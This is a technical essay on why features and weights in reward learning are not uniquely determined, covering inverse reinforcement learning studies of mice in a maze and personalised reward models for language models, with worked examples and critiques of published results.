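Suppose the true reward is r = φ₁ + φ₂, where the two features are perpendicular and have length 1. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus the sum of the squared weights, here with a strength of 1:

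(1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂²

The minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, so the fitted reward is 0.5φ₁ + 0.5φ₂. If we multiply φ₂ by 10 before fitting and call its new weight v, the program minimises (1 − 10v)² + v², which gives v = 10/101, or about 0.099. In the old units, the fitted reward is about 0.01φ₁ + 0.99φ₂.

The larger feature needs only a small weight to have the same effect, so the penalty barely reduces that effect. In general, a feature multiplied by c keeps a fraction c²/(c² + λ) of its effect, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This can change which of two replies gets the higher reward. Suppose reply A scores 4 on φ₁ and 1 on φ₂, and reply B scores 1 and 3. The true reward is 5 for A and 4 for B. The first fit preserves that order, with 2.5 for A and 2 for B. The second gives A 2.99 and B 3.47, so a chatbot trained on it would learn to prefer the worse reply.

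For a general change of basis, the penalty in terms of the old weights is

‖M⁻¹w‖² = wᵀH⁻¹w

with the same H as before. Rotations and reflections therefore leave the ridge fit alone, while rescalings and shears generally change it. A penalty on the size of the reward instead of the weights would avoid this. In the example it would halve the reward in any units, giving 0.5φ₁ + 0.5φ₂ each time.

This distortion fades as data accumulate if the penalty's strength stays fixed, whereas the freedom to choose M remains. With 100 times as much data in the example, the two features keep 99% and 99.99% of their effects. The distortion is more serious with only a handful of answers, as when Shenfeld and colleagues fit a new user's weights with a squared penalty.

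The joint penalty on U and A also changes the reward, but the change does not depend on the initial basis. Suppose an analyst observes R directly and minimises ½‖R − X‖² + λ‖X‖∗ over fitted reward matrices X. The solution reduces each singular value of R by λ, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.3, the animal's early rewards of 0.2 at home and 1.0 at the water become about 0.23 and 0.73. With λ = 0.8, the second singular value becomes zero and the fitted reward is 0.27 at both landmarks at all three times, so the fit no longer shows the change in the animal's goals. Kunin and colleagues found a similar threshold in autoencoders, where directions weaker than the penalty vanish.

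With language models, the penalty usually applies to the numbers that multiply an embedding, so its effect depends on the embedding's coordinates. Even the penalty of Eldagla and colleagues, which treats every M alike, would favour different rewards if someone multiplied one of the embedding's 4,096 coordinates by 10.

### Matching the expert exactly or approximately

Abbeel and Ng did not add a penalty, but they did bound the length of the weights. Let μ list the expected total of each feature over a trajectory, with later steps discounted. The expected reward of a policy is then w · μ. If a learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, and the weights have length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

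|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

So the learner does nearly as well as the expert for any true weights within that bound. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still teaches the argument in this form. In the original, features lie between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, so the weight vector's length is also at most 1.

Both the distance and the bound depend on the features' units. Suppose the true reward is 0.5φ₁ + 0.5φ₂ and ε is 0.1. A learner whose total of φ₂ is 0.1 too low loses 0.05 of reward. If someone divides φ₂ by 10, a shortfall of 0.1 in the new units is a shortfall of 1 in the old ones, which reduces the reward by 0.5. The algorithm still stops there, because the distance is still 0.1. The theorem's guarantee no longer applies, because the true weight on the rescaled feature is 5, which exceeds the bound. The engineer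 doesn't know the true weights, so they can't tell which units satisfy the bound.

The rewards the algorithm tries along the way also change. In one version, the first candidate's weights are the expert's feature totals minus those of a random policy. If the differences are 1 and 1, the candidate reward is φ₁ + φ₂. Multiplying φ₂ by 10 changes the differences to 1 and 10, so the candidate becomes φ₁ + 10 × 10φ₂, or φ₁ + 100φ₂.

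Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, pointed out this hidden assumption and tested what happens when it fails. They built rewards from five features on a 10 × 10 grid, then multiplied the features by random invertible matrices, which kept the true reward in their span. The average error of the learned policy rose from 0.047 to 0.070 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, though its results with the original features varied so widely that this rise alone is weak evidence. For ordinary gradient descent, the error rose from 0.001 to 0.026, mainly because the transformed features slowed the algorithm down.

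Their own method uses natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the policy rather than how much it changes the weights. With very small steps, it goes through the same sequence of policies in every basis, and re-mixing the features did not increase its error. But it can still do worse than ordinary gradients. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim tried both methods on a 24 × 24 grid with 36 features. The natural-gradient policy fell 2.49 short of the expert's value, compared with 0.15 for ordinary gradients.

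Maximum-entropy fitting without a penalty picks the same policy in every basis. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many weights can lead to policies with the expert's feature totals, and that the method chooses the policy with the most entropy. A change of basis turns the totals μ into Mᵀμ, so two policies with equal totals in one basis have equal totals in every basis, and the method always chooses from the same set of policies. If only one reward in the span of the features produces the chosen policy, the fitted reward is the same too. This argument requires an exact match, because totals within 0.1 of each other in one basis may be further apart in another.

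### Priors

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and updates it with the observed behaviour. An independent Gaussian prior on each weight has the same effect on the most probable reward as a squared penalty, so the choice of basis matters in the same way.

The prior also includes assumptions about how rewards are correlated. Suppose an analyst gives the rewards at home and at the water independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. If the analyst learns that the water is worth 1, they still expect home to be worth 0. A colleague uses the features u₁ and u₂ − u₁ and puts the same independent priors on their weights, p and q. The reward at the water is then q, and the reward at home is p − q. If the colleague learns that q is 1, they expect home to be worth −1. Neither of them meant to assume a relationship between the two rewards, but the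 colleague's prior implies that an animal that likes water probably dislikes home.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put independent priors on the reward of each state, in effect using one feature per state. They suggested a uniform prior when the analyst has no information, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states have negligible rewards. The Laplacian prior penalises absolute values, so even rotating the features changes it. For adventure games, they instead used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states because, for example, a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

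A flat prior with no limits on the weights stays flat after any change of basis. A uniform prior between fixed limits changes, because the box of possible weights becomes a slanted shape. Choi and Kim showed that several older methods amount to finding the most probable reward under some prior. Maximum-entropy fitting corresponds to a uniform prior, and maximum-margin planning to a Gaussian one.

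Their experiment also shows that the accuracy of the weights can come largely from the prior, even when the behaviour is enough to learn a good policy. The data were ten trajectories of 50 steps on the 24 × 24 grid, with one feature for each of 36 regions. With the same model of behaviour, changing from a uniform prior to a Gaussian one cut the error in the weights from 4.45 to 0.83. The policy hardly changed, falling short of the expert's value by 0.13 with the uniform prior and 0.16 with the Gaussian. The Gaussian prior was correct by construction, because Choi and Kim had drawn the true weights for these 36 features from it, but an analyst studying a real animal could not be sure that the prior was correct.

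If U and A have independent Gaussian priors centred on zero, every decomposition is exactly as probable as the one with all the signs reversed. Each feature and each weight therefore averages to zero over all decompositions, even when the data clearly show that the reward is not zero. An analyst can average the product UA, but must align the bases before averaging the features.

### Starting values

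Without a penalty, gradient descent still ends at one decomposition. Suppose U and A are plain tables of numbers and the steps are very small. Let G hold the derivatives of the fitting error with respect to the entries of R. Then U changes at the rate −GAᵀ and A at the rate −UᵀG, so UᵀU and AAᵀ both change at the rate

−(UᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀU)

Their difference, UᵀU − AAᵀ, therefore keeps its starting value throughout training.

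In the simplest case, one feature value u and one weight a must multiply to give a reward of 1. If training starts from u = 2 and a = 0, u² − a² stays at 4, and training ends at u = 2.06 and a = 0.49. If it starts from u = 0 and a = 2, it ends at u = 0.49 and a = 2.06. The reward is 1 in both cases, but the second weight is more than four times the first.

If all the entries of U and A start near zero, UᵀU and AAᵀ stay nearly equal. The joint penalty is smallest under the same condition, so a small start can have a similar effect to adding that penalty explicitly. The rotation still depends on the random starting values, because rotating them rotates every later step too. A different random seed can therefore give a different set of features.

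When several rewards fit equally well, the reward the program finds can depend on both the starting weights and the basis, even without a penalty. In the earlier example with the features "at home" and "heading home", any weights a and b with 0.9a + b = 0.9 explain the animal's behaviour. Gradient descent from zero reaches the solution closest to zero, a = 0.45 and b = 0.50. If the analyst first multiplies "heading home" by 10, it reaches a = 0.01 and b = 0.89 after converting back to the original units. The animal then appears to be interested almost entirely in heading home, rather than in both features.

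Starting values also affect larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training was sensitive to them and prone to uninformative weights, so they start from an SVD of the users' answers. Eldagla and colleagues found that changing only the starting values changed validation accuracy by about 0.03, while neighbouring penalty strengths differed by only about 0.001, so they compared all settings from the same start. After full training, the reward direction shared by all users was almost the same from ten different starts, with an average cosine of 0.9999. This is not evidence that the features also agreed, because the training objective does not constrain M.

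### Stopping time

Even when an objective has a unique minimum, training may stop before reaching it. When Bao and colleagues gave the hidden units of an autoencoder unequal penalties, gradient descent quickly found the right span, then turned very slowly towards the right axes. This is because the objective falls steeply as the span improves, but only slightly as the axes turn towards the right ones.

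The problem grows with the number of features. Bao and colleagues derived a lower bound on the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature at the minimum, which governs how slowly gradient descent converges. The bound is about 38 for five principal directions with variances of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and about 6,200 for 20 directions with variances from 20 down to 1. The features' slow rotation barely changes the training or validation error, so a developer who stops when the error levels off may report features whose rotation is left over from the random start.

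Changing the update rule can speed up the rotation. Bao and colleagues added a term that rotates the features directly. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) describes another approach, in which the first unit is updated as if it were alone, the second unit's update accounts only for the first, and so on. This version found the principal components themselves, whereas ordinary training found a mixture of them with the same reconstruction error. For a linear model, an analyst can skip the slow rotation by computing an SVD once the span has settled.

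## What happened when changing goals were inferred from behaviour?

Ashwood et al. and Shehab et al. both learned features and weights from the behaviour of an agent whose goals change over time. Ashwood et al. fitted the features and weights together, using penalties that did not rule out rotations of the features. Shehab et al. first estimated the reward matrix, then used the true features to choose a basis for it, which is possible only in a simulation.

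### Goal maps for mice in a maze

Ashwood and colleagues call each feature a goal map because it assigns a reward to every place. Their model is R = UA, with one column for each time step. It assumes that the mouse follows a maximum-entropy policy and plans at each moment as if its current rewards will not change. This last assumption makes the policies faster to compute, and it isn't obvious that real mice foresee how their goals will change.

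Thirst and fatigue change slowly compared with single decisions, so the weights follow a random walk, in which each weight equals its previous value plus Gaussian noise. To limit the number of settings, Ashwood and colleagues gave this noise the same variance, σ², for every map. They also put a squared penalty of strength λ on the maps.

The algorithm starts from random maps and weights. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to increase the log-probability of the observed choices minus the penalty. Then it holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights to increase the log-probability of the choices plus the log of the random-walk prior. It repeats both steps until the maps and weights settle. Ashwood and colleagues tried different numbers of maps and many values of σ, λ and the discount factor, and compared the fits on held-out trajectories.

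They first tested the method on the simulated 5 × 5 grid, where interest in water fades while interest in home grows. They fitted the model to 80% of 200 trajectories, each 50 steps long. They examined the two-map fit because it predicted the remaining trajectories as well as the three-map fit did. Its maps and weights closely resembled the true ones.

The real data came from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Ten mice that were short of water and ten that were not moved freely through the 127-node maze for seven hours in the dark. Only the thirsty mice had a water port. The mice spent 90% of their time in the maze exploring, and they kept exploring long after they had learned the route to the water.

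Ashwood and colleagues needed trajectories with similar goals at similar times, so they wrote each trip from home as a string of visited nodes, grouped the strings by how many edits turn one into another, and kept the largest group in each cohort. This left 200 trajectories for the thirsty mice and 207 for the others. They gave all trajectories in a cohort the same length by cutting long ones and adding time at home to short ones. The added time was small, but it could explain some of the late rise in the reward for home.

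For the thirsty mice, the fit produced a "water" map with a large reward at the port and a "home" map with a large reward at home. The water weight started high and fell while the home weight rose, and after about six seconds home was worth more than water. Adding a third map did not improve predictions much. The new map nearly duplicated the water map, and the total reward stayed similar.

For the other cohort, the fit produced a "home" map and an "explore" map. The explore map is rewarding at many places, especially at one node near home, and very unrewarding at home. Its weight is positive early in the trajectory, so Ashwood and colleagues concluded that these mice at first want to leave home and explore the maze.

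The fitted rewards predict behaviour well. Of the 200 real trajectories of thirsty mice, 199 reached the port within eight steps. So did 191 of 200 trajectories simulated from the fitted model, but none of those simulated from two models with a fixed reward. This test uses only the total reward, so it supports the reward matrix but not any particular set of maps.

### Why the maps can rotate

Ashwood and colleagues mention that one can rescale the maps or add a constant to the reward without changing behaviour. Their equations also allow the maps to rotate. Write a(t) for the column of weights at time t, with a(0) = 0, and D for the observed trajectories. Because all the maps share one variance, the two fitting steps together maximise

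log P(D | UA) − λ‖U‖² − (1/2σ²) Σ ‖a(t) − a(t − 1)‖²

plus a constant. Let Q be any rotation or reflection, so that QQᵀ is the identity, and replace U with UQ and A with QᵀA. None of the three terms changes:

- (UQ)(QᵀA) = UA, so the behaviour is exactly as probable as before.
- ‖UQ‖² = tr(QᵀUᵀUQ) = tr(UᵀU) = ‖U‖², so the penalty on the maps is the same.
- ‖Qᵀa(t) − Qᵀa(t − 1)‖ = ‖a(t) − a(t − 1)‖, because rotating a step doesn't change its length.

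The last line would generally not hold if the variances differed. With equal variances and two maps, the objective leaves one angle undetermined, and so does the joint squared penalty on U and A.

Ashwood and colleagues calculated the published 95% intervals for the weights from the curvature of the objective with the maps held fixed. The intervals therefore do not account for rotating the maps and weights together, which does not change the objective. A narrow interval around the home weight shows how precisely the data determine that weight for the given maps, but the maps could have been different.

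In the simulations, Ashwood and colleagues aligned the fitted maps with the true ones before comparing them. They tried every order of the maps, flipped signs where that brought the weights closer to the true ones, and shifted and stretched each map to match the true map's highest and lowest values. None of these steps can unmix two maps. If the fit had returned 0.8 × home − 0.6 × water, for example, alignment would have changed this to 1 at home, 0 at the water and 0.43 everywhere else, and the mixing would have been easy to see in the plots. The plotted maps look like plain home and water maps, so the fit that produced them must have ended close to the right rotation.

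The objective can't explain this success, because it has the same value at every rotation. The starting values may have helped, since every map entry started between 0 and 1, which favours maps without large negative values. For the mice, Ashwood and colleagues ran the program from several random starts and chose among the results by held-out likelihood and interpretability. Of these two criteria, only interpretability can favour one rotation over another. This is a sensible way to choose a description, but if researchers select maps because they are easy to name, the ease of naming them is weak evidence that the animal has those separate goals.

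### Did the mice dislike home?

The low value of home in the "explore" map suggests that exploring mice want to avoid home. A rotation can move this aversion out of the explore map. The table uses invented numbers for two places, home and the favoured node nearby, labelled "entrance" for convenience.

| | Home map: home, entrance | Explore map: home, entrance | Early weights | Late weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
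| Before rotation | 0.8, 0 | −0.6, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| After rotation | 1, −0.6 | 0, 0.8 | −0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |

Both rows give the same rewards and the same penalties. The rewards are −0.6 at home and 1 at the entrance early on, then 0.8 at home and 0 at the entrance later. In the first row, the animal loses interest in exploring, and exploring includes avoiding home. In the second, the explore map is zero at home and its weight changes little, while the animal's aversion to home turns into attraction.

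With two maps, such a rotation always exists, because home has one value in each map and one can rotate any pair of numbers until the second is zero. The low value of home in the published explore map may therefore reflect how mice explore or the rotation at which the fit happened to stop, and one can't tell which from the behaviour and the penalties.

The reward itself is also ambiguous. A map that gives 1 everywhere except home, where it gives 0, differs only by a constant from a map that gives −1 at home and 0 elsewhere. Adding a constant doesn't affect behaviour in this model, so behaviour can't be used to distinguish liking everywhere except home equally from disliking home.

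The total rewards support a more modest conclusion that holds for every rotation. Early in the trajectory, the favoured node inside the maze has a higher reward than home, and the reward for home then rises much faster than the average for other places. The node where thirsty mice would have found water has about the average reward.

### Finding the reward matrix first

Shehab and colleagues avoid fitting U and A together because that problem is bilinear: the unknowns multiply each other. Suppose one feature value and one weight must multiply to 1. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both work, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives a product of about 1.56. When the average of two solutions may not be a solution, an algorithm that improves its answer step by step can get stuck. The analyst must also choose the number of features in advance.

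The rewards that explain a known policy satisfy simpler equations, because the unknown rewards r and values ν never multiply each other in the formula of Cao and colleagues. The average of two solutions is therefore also a solution. Shehab and colleagues search among these solutions for the reward matrix with the lowest rank. If a few shared features generate the rewards at all times, this matrix has low rank, so the search needs neither U nor A.

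Minimising rank is still hard because rank, the number of nonzero singular values, changes in jumps. Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This norm is convex, so a solver can find its global minimum, but the matrix it finds may not have the lowest possible rank. A refinement meant to approximate rank more closely gave identical results in their experiments.

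Once they have R, they take any basis for the span of its columns as U and work out the weights. They state that infinitely many choices of U are valid.

Their test used a 5 × 5 grid with a home feature, a water feature and random-walk weights over 50 steps. Before plotting the results, they projected the recovered basis onto the true features. If G holds the true features, the usual least-squares projection is

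M = (UᵀU)⁻¹UᵀG, with U′ = UM and A′ = M⁻¹A

If the span of U contains the true features, U′ equals G whatever basis we start from. For example, starting from the sum and difference of home and water gives home and water again. But if the designers of the simulation had defined the sum and difference as the true features, the same R would have produced perfect plots of those instead. The plots can therefore show whether the method found the right span, but not whether it discovered that home and water are separate.

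Shehab and colleagues report that the method of Ashwood and colleagues gave reasonable but noisier maps. They also ran it on far fewer trajectories, because it does not scale as well. If its maps did not go through the same projection, some of the apparent noise could be mixing that the projection would have removed.

### Testing the reward in new grids

Shehab and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards transfer. They learned each reward in an open grid and computed its optimal policy in two other grids. The blocked grid had added barriers, and the sticky grid had places where every action had a 0.8 probability of leaving the agent where it was. The table gives the log-likelihood, under each policy, of trajectories generated by the optimal policy for the true reward. Values nearer zero are better.

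| Source of the policy | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Reward from nuclear-norm minimisation | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Reward from the method of Ashwood and colleagues | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Fixed reward, given the true features | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Old policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The reward from nuclear-norm minimisation did almost as well as the true reward. In the blocked grid, keeping the old policy worked better than using either of the other two learned rewards, so learning a reward doesn't guarantee better transfer.

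Part of the gap between the methods may come from their assumptions about planning. The simulated agent planned for future changes in its reward, while the method of Ashwood and colleagues assumes that the present reward will last. The results also cover only two new grids and have no error bars.

Changing the basis would leave every number in the table the same, because the policies depend only on UA, but it would change the plots of the features and weights unless someone realigned them. Good transfer is therefore evidence that a method found the right reward, but not evidence for a particular split into features and weights.

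### Animals have no true features to align with

Nobody knows a mouse's true goals, so nobody can project its goal maps onto them. Shehab and colleagues' approach also requires an accurate estimate of the policy at each place and time. In a related experiment, they looked for five sudden changes in a simulated reward. Their algorithm found all five in every run with eight million trajectories, but only about one on average with 200,000, which is still far more than the few hundred in the mouse studies.

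Newer studies of the same maze mostly restrict how goals combine. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume that a mouse is always in one of a few hidden modes, each with its own reward. In the notation R = UA, each column of A then has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If every mode occurs, reordering the features is the only change of basis that preserves this pattern, so for a known R the features can no longer be rotated.

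This approach also handles longer recordings. Ke and colleagues object that Ashwood and colleagues' method needs trajectories that are already similar. Ke and colleagues used 238 trajectories of 500 steps from the thirsty mice and recovered water, home and explore modes. With four modes instead of three, they recovered two explore modes.

The restriction helps only if mice switch between a few fixed rewards. If thirst fades gradually while interest in home grows, the model has to approximate a continuous change with separate modes. A mode's reward is also the total reward while that mode lasts, so it can combine several concerns. For example, in Ke and colleagues' explore mode, arriving at the water port still has a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

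In their model, the reward can also depend on where the mouse was one step earlier. In the explore mode, leaving the port is worth 1.0 and staying there is worth 0.4. Ke and colleagues point out that this fits the design of the port, which gives water at most once every 90 seconds. But a reward that depends on the previous place allows a form of potential shaping. For any function ν, adding

γν(current place) − ν(previous place)

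leaves the policy in that mode unchanged. With their discount factor of 0.95, let ν be 0.3 at the port and 0 elsewhere. The reward for leaving then falls from 1.0 to 0.7, and the reward for arriving rises from 0.7 to 0.985. The same behaviour now suggests that an exploring mouse values reaching the port more than leaving it.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network to estimate from the mouse's history which of several intentions is active. With three intentions, this model's log-likelihood on held-out mouse data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues. The network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes, which may make the comparison too favourable to the newer model.

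The network also gives probabilities instead of certain answers, so the intentions' policies can again be mixed to some extent. Suppose it never gives either of two intentions a probability above 90%. One could replace each intention's policy with a 90:10 blend of the two and adjust the probabilities to compensate. The predictions would stay the same, but the policies and the rewards inferred from them would change.

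*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* lets several features, called motifs, act at once. It learns the motifs from how actions change the animal's situation, then finds weights that explain the animal's behaviour. The paper states that the motifs are identifiable only up to an invertible linear transformation, while their span is unique. In a simulated 3 × 3 grid with nine goals, the recovered rewards correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, which is evidence that the method recovers the reward and the span.

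The paper makes the motifs easier to read by applying principal component analysis to their values. In the maze, this reduced the number of prominent state-action pairs in one motif from 80 to 8. However, the result depends on the basis that training happened to produce. On a large grid, for example, the analysis would return almost pure home and water features if it started from home and water features of different sizes, but two blends if it started from "home" and "home or water".

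The paper also reports that most motifs in the maze mainly serve one of three behaviours (seeking water, seeking home or exploring), and attributes this to competition between motivations. That pattern depends on the basis too. If one motif serves only water-seeking and another only home-seeking, their sum and difference each serve both.

The mice's true rewards are unknown, so the paper compares its recovered rewards with those another method inferred from the same behaviour. It also compares both with an idealised map that rewards only the port when the mouse seeks water and only home when it seeks home. Both sets of rewards correlated with this map at about 0.4. The two methods found similar rewards, but neither comparison tests the choice of motifs.

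These studies agree that mice seek water, return home and explore, but their descriptions of the exploring reward differ.

| Work | Mice | Reward or policy when exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Not short of water | High at many places, highest near home, very low at home |
| Ke and colleagues | Thirsty | High away from home, and still substantial for arriving at the port |
| *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs* | Thirsty | Fairly uniform, but lower near the port |
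| Sheng and colleagues | Thirsty | No dominant destination |

The choice of basis is only one possible reason for these differences, because the cohorts and the definitions of exploring also differ. The motif study defines exploring as the behaviour left after removing directed trips to the port and to home, and this definition could by itself lower the inferred reward near the port. Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that mice spend most of their time in the maze exploring doesn't depend on any of these models, but the reward that drives the exploring is still uncertain.

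## What do personalised reward models recover about people?

Personalised reward models share their features, called base reward functions, across people and give each person their own weights. For a new person, an algorithm keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. This is logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima, so a few dozen answers can be enough.

Three research groups proposed this design at about the same time. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF, Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model (*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, 2025). The table compares these versions with three related methods.

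| Method | Features | A person's weights |
|---|---|---|
| PReF | Outputs of a neural network | Any sign, with a squared penalty |
| LoRe | Weighted sums of an existing reward model's embedding | Never negative, and add up to 1 |
| Reward-feature model | Outputs of a fine-tuned language model | Any sign |
| Variational Reward Factorization | Outputs of a fine-tuned language model | Never negative, and add up to 1 |
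| Decomposed Reward Models | Principal components of embedding differences | Never negative, and add up to 1 |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Weighted sums of an existing reward model's embedding | Any sign, with a shared part and a personal part |

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the runaway growth of their features or weights to the freedom to choose M. Their squared penalty on the weights made training more stable but still allows rotations of the features.

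LoRe's constraint rules out many changes of basis, though not always all of them, and it also limits what a base function can mean. Suppose everyone values accuracy equally and people differ only over formality, so that a person's reward is accuracy + s × formality, with s between −1 and 1. If a model has two base functions and the weights add up to 1, both functions must contain accuracy in full. For example, they could be

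- accuracy + formality
- accuracy − formality

A person with s = 0.5 then has weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Neither function scores formality alone. The functions accuracy + 2 × formality and accuracy − 2 × formality would fit equally well, with weights of 0.625 and 0.375, so in this case the constraint doesn't determine the basis.

### Do the base functions score styles?

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, each base function scores a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality. In its method, a network takes a person's past comparisons and returns a bell-shaped distribution over a 64-dimensional space. This distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate. Each base function also has a distribution in that space, and the function gets a larger weight the closer its distribution is to the person's. A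 penalty keeps the base functions' distributions apart, but it doesn't act on the functions themselves, so they could still overlap.

After training, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced style labels such as "direct & structured" and "empathetic & principled". For each base function, it read ten comparisons from the five people nearest to that function and described what drove their choices. But a person's choices depend on their whole reward, including whatever everyone values, so the labels describe groups of people rather than base functions. A more direct test would take pairs of replies that differ only in formality and check whether only one base function's score changes.

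This method does have a reason to prefer one basis over another, because its predicted probabilities depend on how the reward is split. Let μ be the difference in a person's reward between two replies. The predicted probability of picking the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−μ / √(1 + πv/8)))

where v measures how much the base functions disagree about the difference. It is their variance around μ, weighted by the person's weights. Take a person with s = 0 and two replies that differ by 2 in accuracy and by 1 in formality. With either pair of base functions above, both weights are 0.5 and μ is 2. But the base functions' own differences are 3 and 1 for the first pair, and 4 and 0 for the second. This makes v either 1 or 4, and the predicted probability either 84% or 78%. The data can therefore favour one pair, but only because the method assumes that people are harder to predict when their base functions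 disagree. That is a different matter from whether people think in terms of those functions.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on simulated users with known tastes, and reported labels for the learned axes such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". They built the data from seven pairs of opposite traits, including formal and informal, and verbose and concise. GPT-4 wrote the labels after reading the responses at either end of each axis. The axes were the principal components of the feature values, rather than the base functions that training produced. Taking principal components is sensible because it removes the rotations that the penalty on the weights leaves free. It doesn't remove rescalings and shears, so the axes still depend on where training stopped.

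The design of the data also helped. Each simulated user had two traits from different pairs of opposites, and the 84 users covered every combination. Each pair therefore mattered to 24 users, half on each side, and no two traits tended to go together. If users care equally about their two traits, the matrix AAᵀ is 24 times the identity, so the users' tastes favour no rotation over any other. The principal components then depend on how the responses vary. If formality and length vary independently and by different amounts, the components will be formality and length. The components could be blends of the two with real replies, where formal answers may also be longer.

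Barreto and colleagues interpret each learned feature as a criterion people use, and each weight as how much a person values it. They tested their model on simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as a response's length or number of adverbs. The model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features. After 10 comparisons from a new rater, a version with 32 features predicted about 70% of that rater's choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance. The learned features are therefore useful for prediction, but 32 of them can't match 13 criteria one to one. Surplus features also leave the weights freer to vary, as they did for the animal with a third "home or water" feature.

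Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, obtain features without any training. They take about 550,000 comparisons, subtract the embedding of each rejected response from that of the preferred one, and use the principal components of these differences as features. The components are perpendicular and their signs are arbitrary. They call the results Decomposed Reward Models and say that these capture distinct aspects of preference.

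However, the components depend very little on what anyone preferred. Principal components come from averages of zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. Swapping the two responses turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so preferences can affect the components only through the average of z, which the method subtracts first. The features therefore describe how responses differ from each other, and the method uses preferences later, when it weights the features for a particular user.

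Luo and colleagues tested the 100 largest components on questions about particular qualities to find out what the features mean. In a reward model built on Gemma-2B, component 9 was the best at picking the funnier response, with 96% accuracy, and tied for best at picking the more user-friendly one, with 80%. Component 12 was best for both storytelling and creative language. In a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, humour shared its best component with creative language instead. Picking the best of 100 components on the test questions themselves inflates these scores, but not by enough to explain 96%, since the best of 100 random guessers would get about 64% on 80 questions. The components contain information about humour, but which qualities share a component depends on the model.

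### Does personalising improve predictions?

Even if nobody can name the features, they might capture real differences between people. The usual test is whether a personalised model predicts held-out choices better than a single reward model fitted to everyone. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over people whose data trained the features and people new to the model.

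| Model | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by Bose and colleagues: single reward | 86.4 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Tests by Bose and colleagues: LoRe | 93.8 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| Later tests: single reward | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| Later tests: LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| Later tests: variational method | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

The later tests come from the paper on the variational method and used a much smaller language model, so their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The people in PersonalLLM are simulated, and the results here are for its most diverse setting. In TL;DR, 40 paid workers chose between summaries, and in PRISM, participants from 75 countries rated chatbot replies.

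The variational method's largest gain is on the simulated people. Each simulated person's reward is a weighted average of ten reward models, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, as LoRe and the variational method assume. On PRISM, LoRe led by 8.5 points in the first tests but had no lead in the later ones.

The variational method was 1.7 points more accurate than the single reward on PRISM, but the gain may not come from capturing individual preferences better. When *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* replaced the method's loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below that of the single reward. One could test this by giving each person someone else's weights and seeing whether accuracy drops.

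A fault in LoRe's released code casts doubt on its PRISM result. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. The model could pick the preferred response from this formatting alone, and all of the base functions converged on the direction that detected it. After the fault was corrected, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that supplied the embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues say, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, that the fault explains the high published accuracies. They also found that the code pulled the base functions towards the wrong vector, a column from inside the network instead of the reward model's own direction.

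PReF's results on PRISM don't settle whether real people's tastes differ in a predictable way, because the choices were simulated. To learn the features, Shenfeld and colleagues needed different people to judge the same replies, but no two participants in the original data had done so. They therefore had a language model play the participants, using their profiles, and choose between replies.

They also ran a study with 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students. Each volunteer answered 15 questions so that the method could estimate their weights, then compared 15 ordinary GPT-4o replies with personalised ones. The personalised replies won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. But each personalised reply was a revision of the ordinary one, chosen from a large pool using the volunteer's estimated reward, so some revisions may have been better for everyone. A comparison with revisions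 chosen using the average person's reward would have shown how much of the gain came from personalisation.

### Separating shared tastes from personal ones

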